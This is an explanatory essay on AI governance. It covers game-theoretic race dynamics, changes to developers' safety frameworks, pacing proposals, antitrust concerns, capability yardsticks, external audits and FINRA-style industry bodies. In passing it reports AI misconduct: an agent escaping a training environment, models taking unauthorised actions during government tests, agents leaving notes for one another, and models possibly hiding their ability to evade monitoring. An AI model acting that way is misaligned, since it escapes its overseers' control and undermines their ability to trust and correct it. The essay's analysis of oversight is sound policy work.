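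If the rival is careful, the company gets 4 points by rushing and 3 by being careful. If the rival rushes, the company gets 1 by rushing and 0 by being careful. Rushing is worth one extra point whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same numbers, so both rush and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. A mutual promise to be careful doesn't help by itself, because each company still gains a point by breaking it.

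A large enough penalty changes the result. If a company that rushes expects to lose p points in fines, lawsuits or lost business, it gets 4 − p against a careful rival and 1 − p against one that rushes. When p is above 1, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

Caution can also survive without a penalty if the companies meet again and again, as developers do with each generation of models. Suppose each company stays careful until the other rushes, and then rushes for ever. A company that rushes today gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. Caution pays if

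2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 1,

which is true when δ is at least 1/3. Most companies that plan to be around in five years should pass that test easily. But δ also depends on whether there will be a next round. If executives believe that the next model could win the race outright, perhaps by doing the research for its own successors, they may give the future very little weight.

The rival also has to notice the breach. If it notices with probability q, the condition becomes q ≥ (1 − δ) ÷ (2δ). A company that gives the next round half the weight of the present one (δ = 0.5) will stay careful only if its rival has at least a 50% chance of catching it. If δ is 0.9, a chance of about 6% is enough.

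These payoffs describe a company that would most like to rush alone. A company that sincerely cares about safety might value that outcome at 2 instead of 4. It would be careful if it knew its rival would be, but it would still rush if its rival rushed, since a payoff of 1 is better than 0. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability r, it expects 3r from caution and 2r + (1 − r) = 1 + r from rushing. Caution has the higher expected payoff only if r is above one half. Such a company could drop its promise without any change in its values, because it had come to think its rival less likely to be careful.

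### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic gave similar reasons when it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. In 2024 the company had described its commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". That commitment required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

The promise was never quite absolute. The 2024 version let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that it acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Normally, though, Anthropic was to meet its own standard whatever its rivals did.

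Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, ended that rule. The company now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry list unilaterally. Its argument concerns the outcome in which a careful company gets 0, where one developer pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards. Anthropic argued that the least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

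In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. The company had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Federal politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", according to a RAND report, and would probably need help from the national security community.

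Competition only partly explains why safety promises are hard to keep. A developer with no rivals would still face ambiguous tests and the need for security that nobody yet knows how to build. But it could wait, which is much harder for a company that expects others to overtake it.

By Anthropic's account, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It had met its existing standard for biological and chemical weapons on its own and at reasonable cost. Anthropic loosened the promise before a rival forced it to, because it expected the promise to become too expensive to keep.

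Critics can reasonably object that a promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing puts a developer at a disadvantage, and that Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to accept much disadvantage. The Future of Life Institute's experts objected to several companies' weakened pledges that summer. Anthropic's best answer is that it could have kept the old wording and defined the future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply. It said it had considered this and rejected it as contrary to the policy's spirit. An openly weaker promise is better than a strong one that can be evaded through loose definitions, but the public still lost a commitment that would have applied even if every other developer had been careless.

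Version 3.0 does make the reasoning easier to see. Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers already create, the report must compare their models and safeguards with its own. When this argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps appoint directors, must both approve the report. A chief executive can therefore no longer use a rival's behaviour as an excuse unless several other people agree.

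### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic would do in three competitive situations. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Would it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
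| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix contains no promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and careless. This is the most dangerous situation, and it is when both companies in the game rush.

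The commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all relevant competitors are careful, so it also becomes less likely to apply as their number grows. If Anthropic has four relevant competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of containing the risk, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about safeguards that its competitors may keep secret, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

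Other developers had already written similar conditions. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It said it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It says that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone adopts them, and that the company's adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

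OpenAI's conditions are the most useful of these for an outsider, because a journalist could at least check whether the company had announced a change. They also limit how far standards can fall, since OpenAI must stay above a careless rival's level. But OpenAI itself judges whether the rival's system is risky and whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, at a time when it would probably like a reason to lower its own standards.

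### Reputation, customers and liability

The two leading developers each held back on their own in 2026, although the game assumes that a company gains nothing from being careful alone. OpenAI said that in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

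In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues that restraint can benefit an AI company. He says many recruits joined his company because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and considers it strong, though he accepts that commercial competition also pushes the other way.

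Amodei is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures, but skilled researchers are scarce enough to make the mechanism plausible. In the game, a reputation for caution worth more than one point to a company has the same effect as a penalty of more than one point. Recruits would have to see the caution, however, so a company gets little credit for an extra month of testing that nobody hears about.

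Customers could push developers toward caution or away from it, since a hospital may prefer a careful supplier while a software firm wants whichever model currently writes the best code. Liability more clearly encourages caution, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But courts act after someone has been harmed and can trace the harm to the company. An expected judgment of 0.8 points would not quite deter rushing by itself, but adding a reputational loss of 0.5 points would bring the total to 1.3, which is enough.

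The game is too pessimistic as a forecast, but it helps identify when self-restraint is most likely to fail. A six-week delay is a modest sacrifice for a company near the front, and neither company has yet held back for a year while a careless rival overtook it.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that each company's separate efforts were enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Second, after the Hugging Face breach, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

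Amodei did not ask for a halt. Developers would go on training models but take enough time to make them safe, and he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its training processes as well as its finished models.
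2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to using the evaluators and had begun working with some by November. In the game, evaluators make it more likely that others will notice a breach. This works even if only one company uses them, though that company learns nothing about its rivals in return for showing them that it is being careful. That still helps, because a sincere rival will hold back only if it thinks the other company is more likely than not to be cautious.

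The agreement on limits would do more because it would define what counts as a breach, but it is also harder to reach. The third step is harder still, and without it an American agreement would leave every Chinese developer free to continue.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the competitors control it. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to the plan, which may be a sign that the danger worries even fierce competitors, that a slower race would suit the companies already ahead, or both.

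### Antitrust law

An agreement between developers to slow down looks a lot like a cartel. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more for less. In the game, a cartel and a safety agreement both move each company from 1 point to 3, because the payoffs leave out everyone except the companies. The two agreements differ in whether the public is better off when the companies hold back.

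The legal risk appeared within days. On 19 September, Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reported fears among US competition specialists that a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement. By 21 September, four developers faced a lawsuit alleging one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the claim that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers. Even unproven, the allegation gives each company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives from discussing release dates with rivals.

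Amodei had acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

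A company in a prisoner's dilemma has an honest reason to ask for a regulator to bind everyone and, until one does, for permission to make a binding deal with its rivals. But a company that wanted to protect its lead would ask for the same two things, so the requests are weak evidence of its motives.

An agreement's effect on competition depends on its terms. A limit on how fast each company may progress tends to keep the companies in their present order. A fixed limit on capability would stop the leaders first and let others catch up, so incumbents would probably like it much less. Either limit could still favour large companies if proving a model safe costs every company about the same, because a newcomer has less revenue to pay for it.

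Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for every kind of safety cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One answer it offered was that existing principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. That seems most convincing for shared tests and warnings about vulnerabilities, which don't reduce what customers can buy. It is weakest for an agreement to delay products, which pacing requires. If a government set the limit itself, the companies wouldn't have to agree on one.

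### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They proposed that the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition, on the grounds that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. OpenAI wants developers to keep competing below a shared limit.

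Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In the game, each company still gets its extra point for rushing if an agreement lacks those parts.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and perplexity measures how well it does this. For each word or piece of a word in a test text, researchers record the probability p that the model gave it. The loss is the average of −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

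Publishing these figures helps competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that they give rivals "a clearer picture of where we stand", which he thought was worth accepting for shared safety measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures, saying in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that he was "responding in kind". This is a small example of how repeated play can work. OpenAI made a concession that Anthropic could see, and Anthropic matched it within weeks.

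### Kaplan's objections to the yardstick

Kaplan considers loss useful for research but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples from older OpenAI models.

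| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could get around the limit with almost no sacrifice by adjusting its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would focus more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

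In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models with public weights to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress if companies obeyed it. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months, or 16 to 34 months across the interval. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most that a limit could achieve, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. He is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Even a delay of a few months could be useful to people who want more time for safety research.

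Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers that OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to avoid, but they are harder to measure. A model might hide its ability to evade monitoring, and a company's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research relies heavily on judgement.

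Even loss is not yet a common measure. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, each company calculates it on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights. A shared limit would need at least a shared test text, kept secret so that nobody could train on it, and someone outside the companies to run the test. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could run it if his competitors gave them access.

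## External audits and supervised industry bodies

Outsiders can test a developer's models or inspect its procedures, usually one company at a time, without the government having to license the developer. Such testing of AI models is already common. A more ambitious plan is a supervised industry body that every frontier developer would have to join, and that would write rules, examine its members and punish those who break them. This is still only a proposal, and its supporters argue mostly by analogy with how the United States regulates stockbrokers.

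### Who chooses the auditor

How much the public can rely on an audit depends on who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see, and who may publish the findings. These conditions differ between a company's internal auditors, evaluators it hires, and auditors someone else assigns to it.

Internal auditors check the rest of the company and report directly to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) trace the practice to the 1930s and describe it as standard among listed companies and financial firms. A chief audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. In principle the auditors can interview staff and see code, logs and incident records. At OpenAI, for example, they could have run a practice security alert months before the real one in June 2026 and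 watched what the on-call staff did. But the company pays them, and the public doesn't normally see their reports. A company can outsource the work to make it more independent, but this lets more people see its secrets.

An outside evaluator doesn't depend on the company for promotion but may want to be invited back. The evaluator's contract with the company determines what it can see and publish. An auditor assigned by an agency or industry body has less reason to please the company, especially if the fee comes from a common fund.

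| | Internal audit | Evaluator the company hires | Auditor someone else assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The company | The company | An agency or industry body |
| Who pays | The company | Usually the company or the evaluator's own funders | Ideally a common fund or the government |
| Access | Potentially everything | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the law or the body's rules require |
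| Who may publish | The company; the auditors report to its board | Often the evaluator, after the company's review | The auditor or the assigning body, if the rules allow it |

### Testing a frontier model from outside

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 show what an outsider can learn about a current model. The institute is a government body, so the developers didn't choose it as they would a contractor, and the public learned how many unauthorised actions each model had taken. The institute had generous access, with key safeguards off, but still couldn't fully explain the behaviour. OpenAI, by contrast, could trace its own agents' habits to rewards in training.

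The tests that companies arrange for their own models vary widely. The Future of Life Institute compared the arrangements for leading models of 2025, based partly on the companies' own survey answers.

| Model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Nine named organisations, including METR and CAISI | Two to three weeks | Testers, after company review; no approval needed for independent tests of the released model |
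| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed organisations, paid by Google | Three to five weeks | Google's own experts rated the harms and wrote the reports |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The UK institute and Apollo Research, which tests for deception | Not stated | Testers, after company review |
| xAI's Grok 4 | Unnamed organisations | More than five weeks | Testers, after company review |
| Z.ai's GLM-4.6 | A research academy under a Chinese ministry | Not stated | Testers, without approval after release |

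The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

OpenAI used the most named testers, but one of the nine was Microsoft, a major investor. OpenAI also had the final say over which of the testers' findings went into its system card, although METR published its own full report. The outside tests of GPT-5 finished only after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly among its own staff. xAI, which scored badly on almost everything else, said it had finished its outside tests before broad internal use.

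The Council on Foreign Relations points out that companies usually grant access one release at a time, under a non-disclosure agreement. A tester who embarrasses a company may therefore have more difficulty getting access to its next model. Anthropic's recent offer of continuing access to embedded evaluators should reduce that problem, but no law stops the company from withdrawing the offer. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

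These tests also cover only part of what can go wrong. Gomez and colleagues found that developers commission outside assessments of particular abilities and safeguards and obtain security certificates, but found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies complied with their safety frameworks.

### Following a plan and having a good one

An auditor who does check a framework can ask whether the company followed it or whether the framework was good enough. In the earlier example, a model breaks into a test network in 2% of its tries. If its developer's framework requires only five attempts, with extra safeguards if any of them succeeds, there is about a 90% chance (0.98⁵) that all five fail and the developer complies without adding safeguards.

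The company runs the five attempts, records no success, gets the right executive to sign the form and releases the model. An auditor who checks compliance passes the company because every document is in order, while one who checks adequacy fails it because five attempts are too few when an attacker can easily make a hundred.

Compliance audits can favour weaker plans if customers see only whether a company passed or failed. A company that promises a hundred attempts and makes ninety has broken its framework, so it looks worse than a less careful company that promises five and makes five.

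Still, compliance audits can answer questions that outsiders currently can't. The researchers who scored the White House commitments couldn't tell whether a company had no insider-threat programme or just hadn't disclosed one. An auditor with access to the company could quickly find out.

Gomez and colleagues also expect an audit of a model's behaviour to go out of date quickly, as people find new ways around its safeguards, and an audit of who may stop a release to stay current much longer. They cite an estimate that a major model comes out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends certifying processes and continuous monitoring, rather than a single model at one point in time, because the science of measuring models is immature.

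According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, audits under Illinois' SB 315 check whether a company follows its own framework. GAAIA, a federal bill, would also have auditors judge whether the company's measures were adequate and recommend changes, but the draft gave nobody the power to make the company adopt them. An adequacy audit can still be useful because the company would have to explain why it rejected an expert's advice, at least if that advice became public.

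### Google's auditors and Anthropic's evaluators

Google and Anthropic both proposed compulsory or regular outside review in June 2026, but they gave the reviewer different jobs. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) recommends annual "procedural" audits of whether a developer has followed its framework. Established audit firms could perform these. Audits against common technical standards would come later, once an industry body had adopted such standards. Anthropic wants evaluators to assess the danger themselves and say whether they disagree with the developer's assessment.

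| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Is the developer's assessment of the risk right? |
| Who selects | The developer contracts with the auditor | The developer, though an agency could assign evaluators |
| Access | A predefined set of documents, such as model cards | The unredacted risk report, the most capable models and answers to questions |
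| Who sees the result | The industry body, in confidence | The public, apart from confidential details |

Google would also let a company respond to the findings and submit a plan for fixing problems before the auditor finalised the report. This is sensible if the aim is to fix the problems, but the final report should still record what was wrong and for how long, since the company may have released a model in the meantime.

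Google limits the documents to protect trade secrets and keep audits consistent. The limit would make some problems very hard to find, such as the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another. Keeping reports confidential is easier to justify, because a list of unfixed security holes would help attackers. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) suggests giving the public a summary as a compromise, with narrow exceptions for real security risks and trade secrets.

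Anthropic's proposed rules deal more directly with independence. Evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer, which would presumably have ruled out Microsoft as a tester of GPT-5. They would have to certify their independence and disclose their funding, shareholdings and board seats. Anthropic also suggests a waiting period before an evaluator's staff could take certain jobs, and a common fund to pay for evaluations.

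Its most interesting suggestion concerns "evaluator shopping", in which a developer looks for whoever will ask the least of it. Suppose there are five evaluators, and each has an independent 20% chance of approving a developer with inadequate safeguards. If the developer can consult all five privately and publish only a favourable review, its chance of getting one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If an agency assigns one of the five evaluators at random and the developer must accept the result, any given evaluator has a 20% chance of being chosen. Anthropic proposes that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and perhaps assign the highly rated ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

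Random assignment needs a reasonable number of good evaluators, and Anthropic admits there aren't enough yet. If only two organisations can assess biological risk properly, choosing between them at random won't achieve much. Choosing from a larger group could mean that a specialist in cyberattacks is assigned to assess biological risk. Random assignment is also optional in Anthropic's plan, so a legislature could adopt the rest and let developers pick their own evaluators.

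Auditors compete too, and careful ones charge more. An auditor argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market must protect those who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The six signatories of the White House Accord are to hire auditors by 31 December, and they can currently choose cheap, undemanding ones. One possible remedy is a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies and is on Google's list of models for AI oversight.

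### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 would reward developers that choose outside verification. Thomas describes a state commission that would set standards for "independent verification organizations" and license them. These organisations could then grant verified developers a liability benefit, which would put them in a better legal position than unverified developers if someone sued over harm from their models.

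The right size for the benefit would be hard to set. Suppose verification costs a developer $30 million a year, including delays, and the developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages. If the benefit halved the damages, the developer would save $25 million and stay out. If it removed 80% of them, the developer would save $40 million and join. But the developer would then expect to pay only $10 million for the harm it caused, and would have less reason to prevent any danger its verifier had missed. The people harmed would bear more of the loss themselves.

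Anthropic's federal framework rejects this bargain, saying that compliance should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. Developers would still face the threat of lawsuits, but the law would have to compel them to take part because it would not offer them these protections in return.

Thomas objects to SB 813 on other grounds. Developers would have no direct role in setting the standards, so the commission could lack the necessary technical knowledge, and a careless company could decline to join. Thomas also discusses "private governance", a related idea in which several certified bodies offer their members a liability shield. If one member's failure gets a body decertified, all of its members can lose the shield. Members would therefore have a reason to watch one another, but a weaker reason in a body with only two or three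 members.

The bill was still pending in April 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) describes the frontier laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Verification in exchange for protection from lawsuits would be a different approach.

### How FINRA governs stockbrokers

A supervised self-regulatory organisation doesn't have to attract members, because membership is compulsory. US brokerage firms and their registered representatives must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and they have no rival body to choose instead. FINRA's rules bind more than 3,000 member firms, so a broker who finds a rule expensive knows that competitors must follow it too.

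Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is nearly as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that supervises FINRA. The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. The board currently has twelve public governors and ten from industry, according to Thomas.

FINRA writes rules on matters such as employee supervision, record-keeping and fraud, and the SEC can overrule it. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, though the public then has 60 days to comment and the SEC can reverse them. Major changes need public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. A similar body for AI could use the quick route to replace a test that every new model had learned to pass, and the slow route to decide what should happen to a model that failed.

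FINRA can fine a firm, suspend it, bar it permanently, or order it to compensate customers. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

### Three designs for an AI body

Thomas proposed an AI version of this system in April 2026. In June, Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), citing Thomas' article. Demis Hassabis followed with a personal essay in July, and Thomas published a more detailed design later that month.

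Google's paper gives the least detail on enforcement. The FARO would maintain standards and tests, oversee the annual audits and verify companies' safety practices before they launched frontier models. Each developer would attest before a major release that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate standards. Google describes comparable bodies as enforcing binding rules, but doesn't specify what the FARO could do if an attestation was false or a model seemed dangerous.

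In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis concentrates on testing. The body he proposes would update its tests perhaps every quarter at first. It would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. Hassabis would make the review compulsory only once the tests had proved reliable, and would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger was serious enough.

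Thomas would expand the supervising agency's role by letting it ask the body for a rule on a specified subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Existing agencies have parts of this power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's body to propose a standard but can't impose consequences for a poor response, while the SEC can add to or delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises. Thomas hopes the threat of a government rule would keep the industry from writing one set of rules and then stopping.

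| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body | Thomas's organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with a frontier model, at first one trained with 10²⁶ operations | Those whose models reach set scores on capability tests | Those with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, until the supervisor changes the threshold |
| Who writes the rules | The body, working with federal experts | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body's staff, with approval from its board and the supervisor |
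| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Independent members outnumber industry by two or three |
| Supervisor | A department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy | A federal overseer, not named | A new agency built from CAISI within the Commerce Department |
| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | A charge on providers of computing power |
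| Power to stop a release | Not spelled out | None at first; later, a model must pass to be deployed | Yes; a model must pass safety tests even for internal use |

Thomas's rule on internal use could have covered the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion, but a review tied to release, like Hassabis's, would not have. Axios contrasts Hassabis's gradual approach with Dario Amodei's preference for a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

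The three plans also treat foreign models differently. Hassabis would apply the tests to frontier models from any country, including those with public weights. Thomas would do the same but give foreign companies no vote. American cloud companies could offer a foreign closed model only after the body had certified it. A business deploying an open model would have to use a version on the supervisor's register and declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. That would cover most business use, though a determined individual could still download the model.

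Hassabis told Axios that he hoped a body would be operating within months, ideally "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. But the draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

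OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said how it would enforce the standards.

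Common standards and certified auditors would be useful even from a voluntary body. But the Standards Authority would lack the features that make FINRA powerful. A developer could refuse to join, or could leave after an unwelcome decision. An agreement among the three to delay a product could also bring another antitrust lawsuit like September's. Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create an antitrust exception for safety cooperation. Until then, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability, and federal agencies could buy AI only from companies that met the body's standards.

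### Capture by the members

The members of an industry body would pay for it and supply much of its expertise, so they might come to control it. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this risk with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Another warning comes from the 1990s, when dealers on the Nasdaq exchange avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The scandal led the SEC to require more diverse boards, with seats for the public.

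Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an industry body would at least bring some of that influence into a formal process with public comment. Independent governors would hold the majority. The charge on computing power would also make the body's income less dependent on any one developer, because cloud companies would collect it from all their customers.

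This addresses the problem of money well, but the problem of appointments less well. Under Thomas's design, a new independent governor needs majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. On a board with five industry governors and seven independents, three industry votes could block the appointment of any critic of the companies. Thomas wants independents whom the industry respects, but the industry may most respect people who rarely challenge it.

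Even on a board with a proper majority, public members can develop conflicts of interest of their own, a risk the Council on Foreign Relations calls "composition drift". The Council would also divide the work, so that industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral money would pay for defining "safe", and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. Gondwe would add limits on officials moving between the body and its members. Gondwe also objects to Google's wish for a board that balances safety against "speed to market in a global race", because a company could then present almost any delay as a threat to the country.

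### A dozen members instead of 3,000

FINRA can offend any one broker without serious consequences for itself. A similar body for AI developers might have only about a dozen members, each rich and politically influential, and some with stakes in others, as Google has in Anthropic. If the members elected each industry governor by simple majority, seven allied companies out of twelve could fill every industry seat on the board.

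Thomas first wanted each company to have its own seat but later preferred elections, because a governor who needs several companies' votes is less likely to push a rule that helps only one. The later design also gives independent governors terms of more than four years and lets the supervisor act directly against a member if the body doesn't. Safety staff at each company would have their own committee, which could communicate directly with the board.

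Having few companies to oversee also has an advantage, because a regulator with only twelve could put a permanent team on each. Bernie Madoff, by contrast, ran a huge fraud among thousands of brokers, and FINRA created a whistleblower office afterwards. Thomas also expects the members to want their rivals examined. That seems likely when one company has broken a rule that the others obey, but if they all find the same rule expensive, they may be content to leave it unenforced.

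### Protection for incumbents

Steele worries that regulation could lock in a system that benefits a few existing companies and their investors while harming the public. Companies that help write the rules could choose tests that suit their own models, or demand paperwork that a newcomer can't afford.

Thomas thinks this danger is smaller for frontier AI than for small brokerages, since training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That adds 1% to a $2 billion training budget, but 20% to the budget of a newcomer that has found a way to train a comparable model for $100 million. Thomas's argument is therefore convincing for today's leading developers but gets weaker as training gets cheaper.

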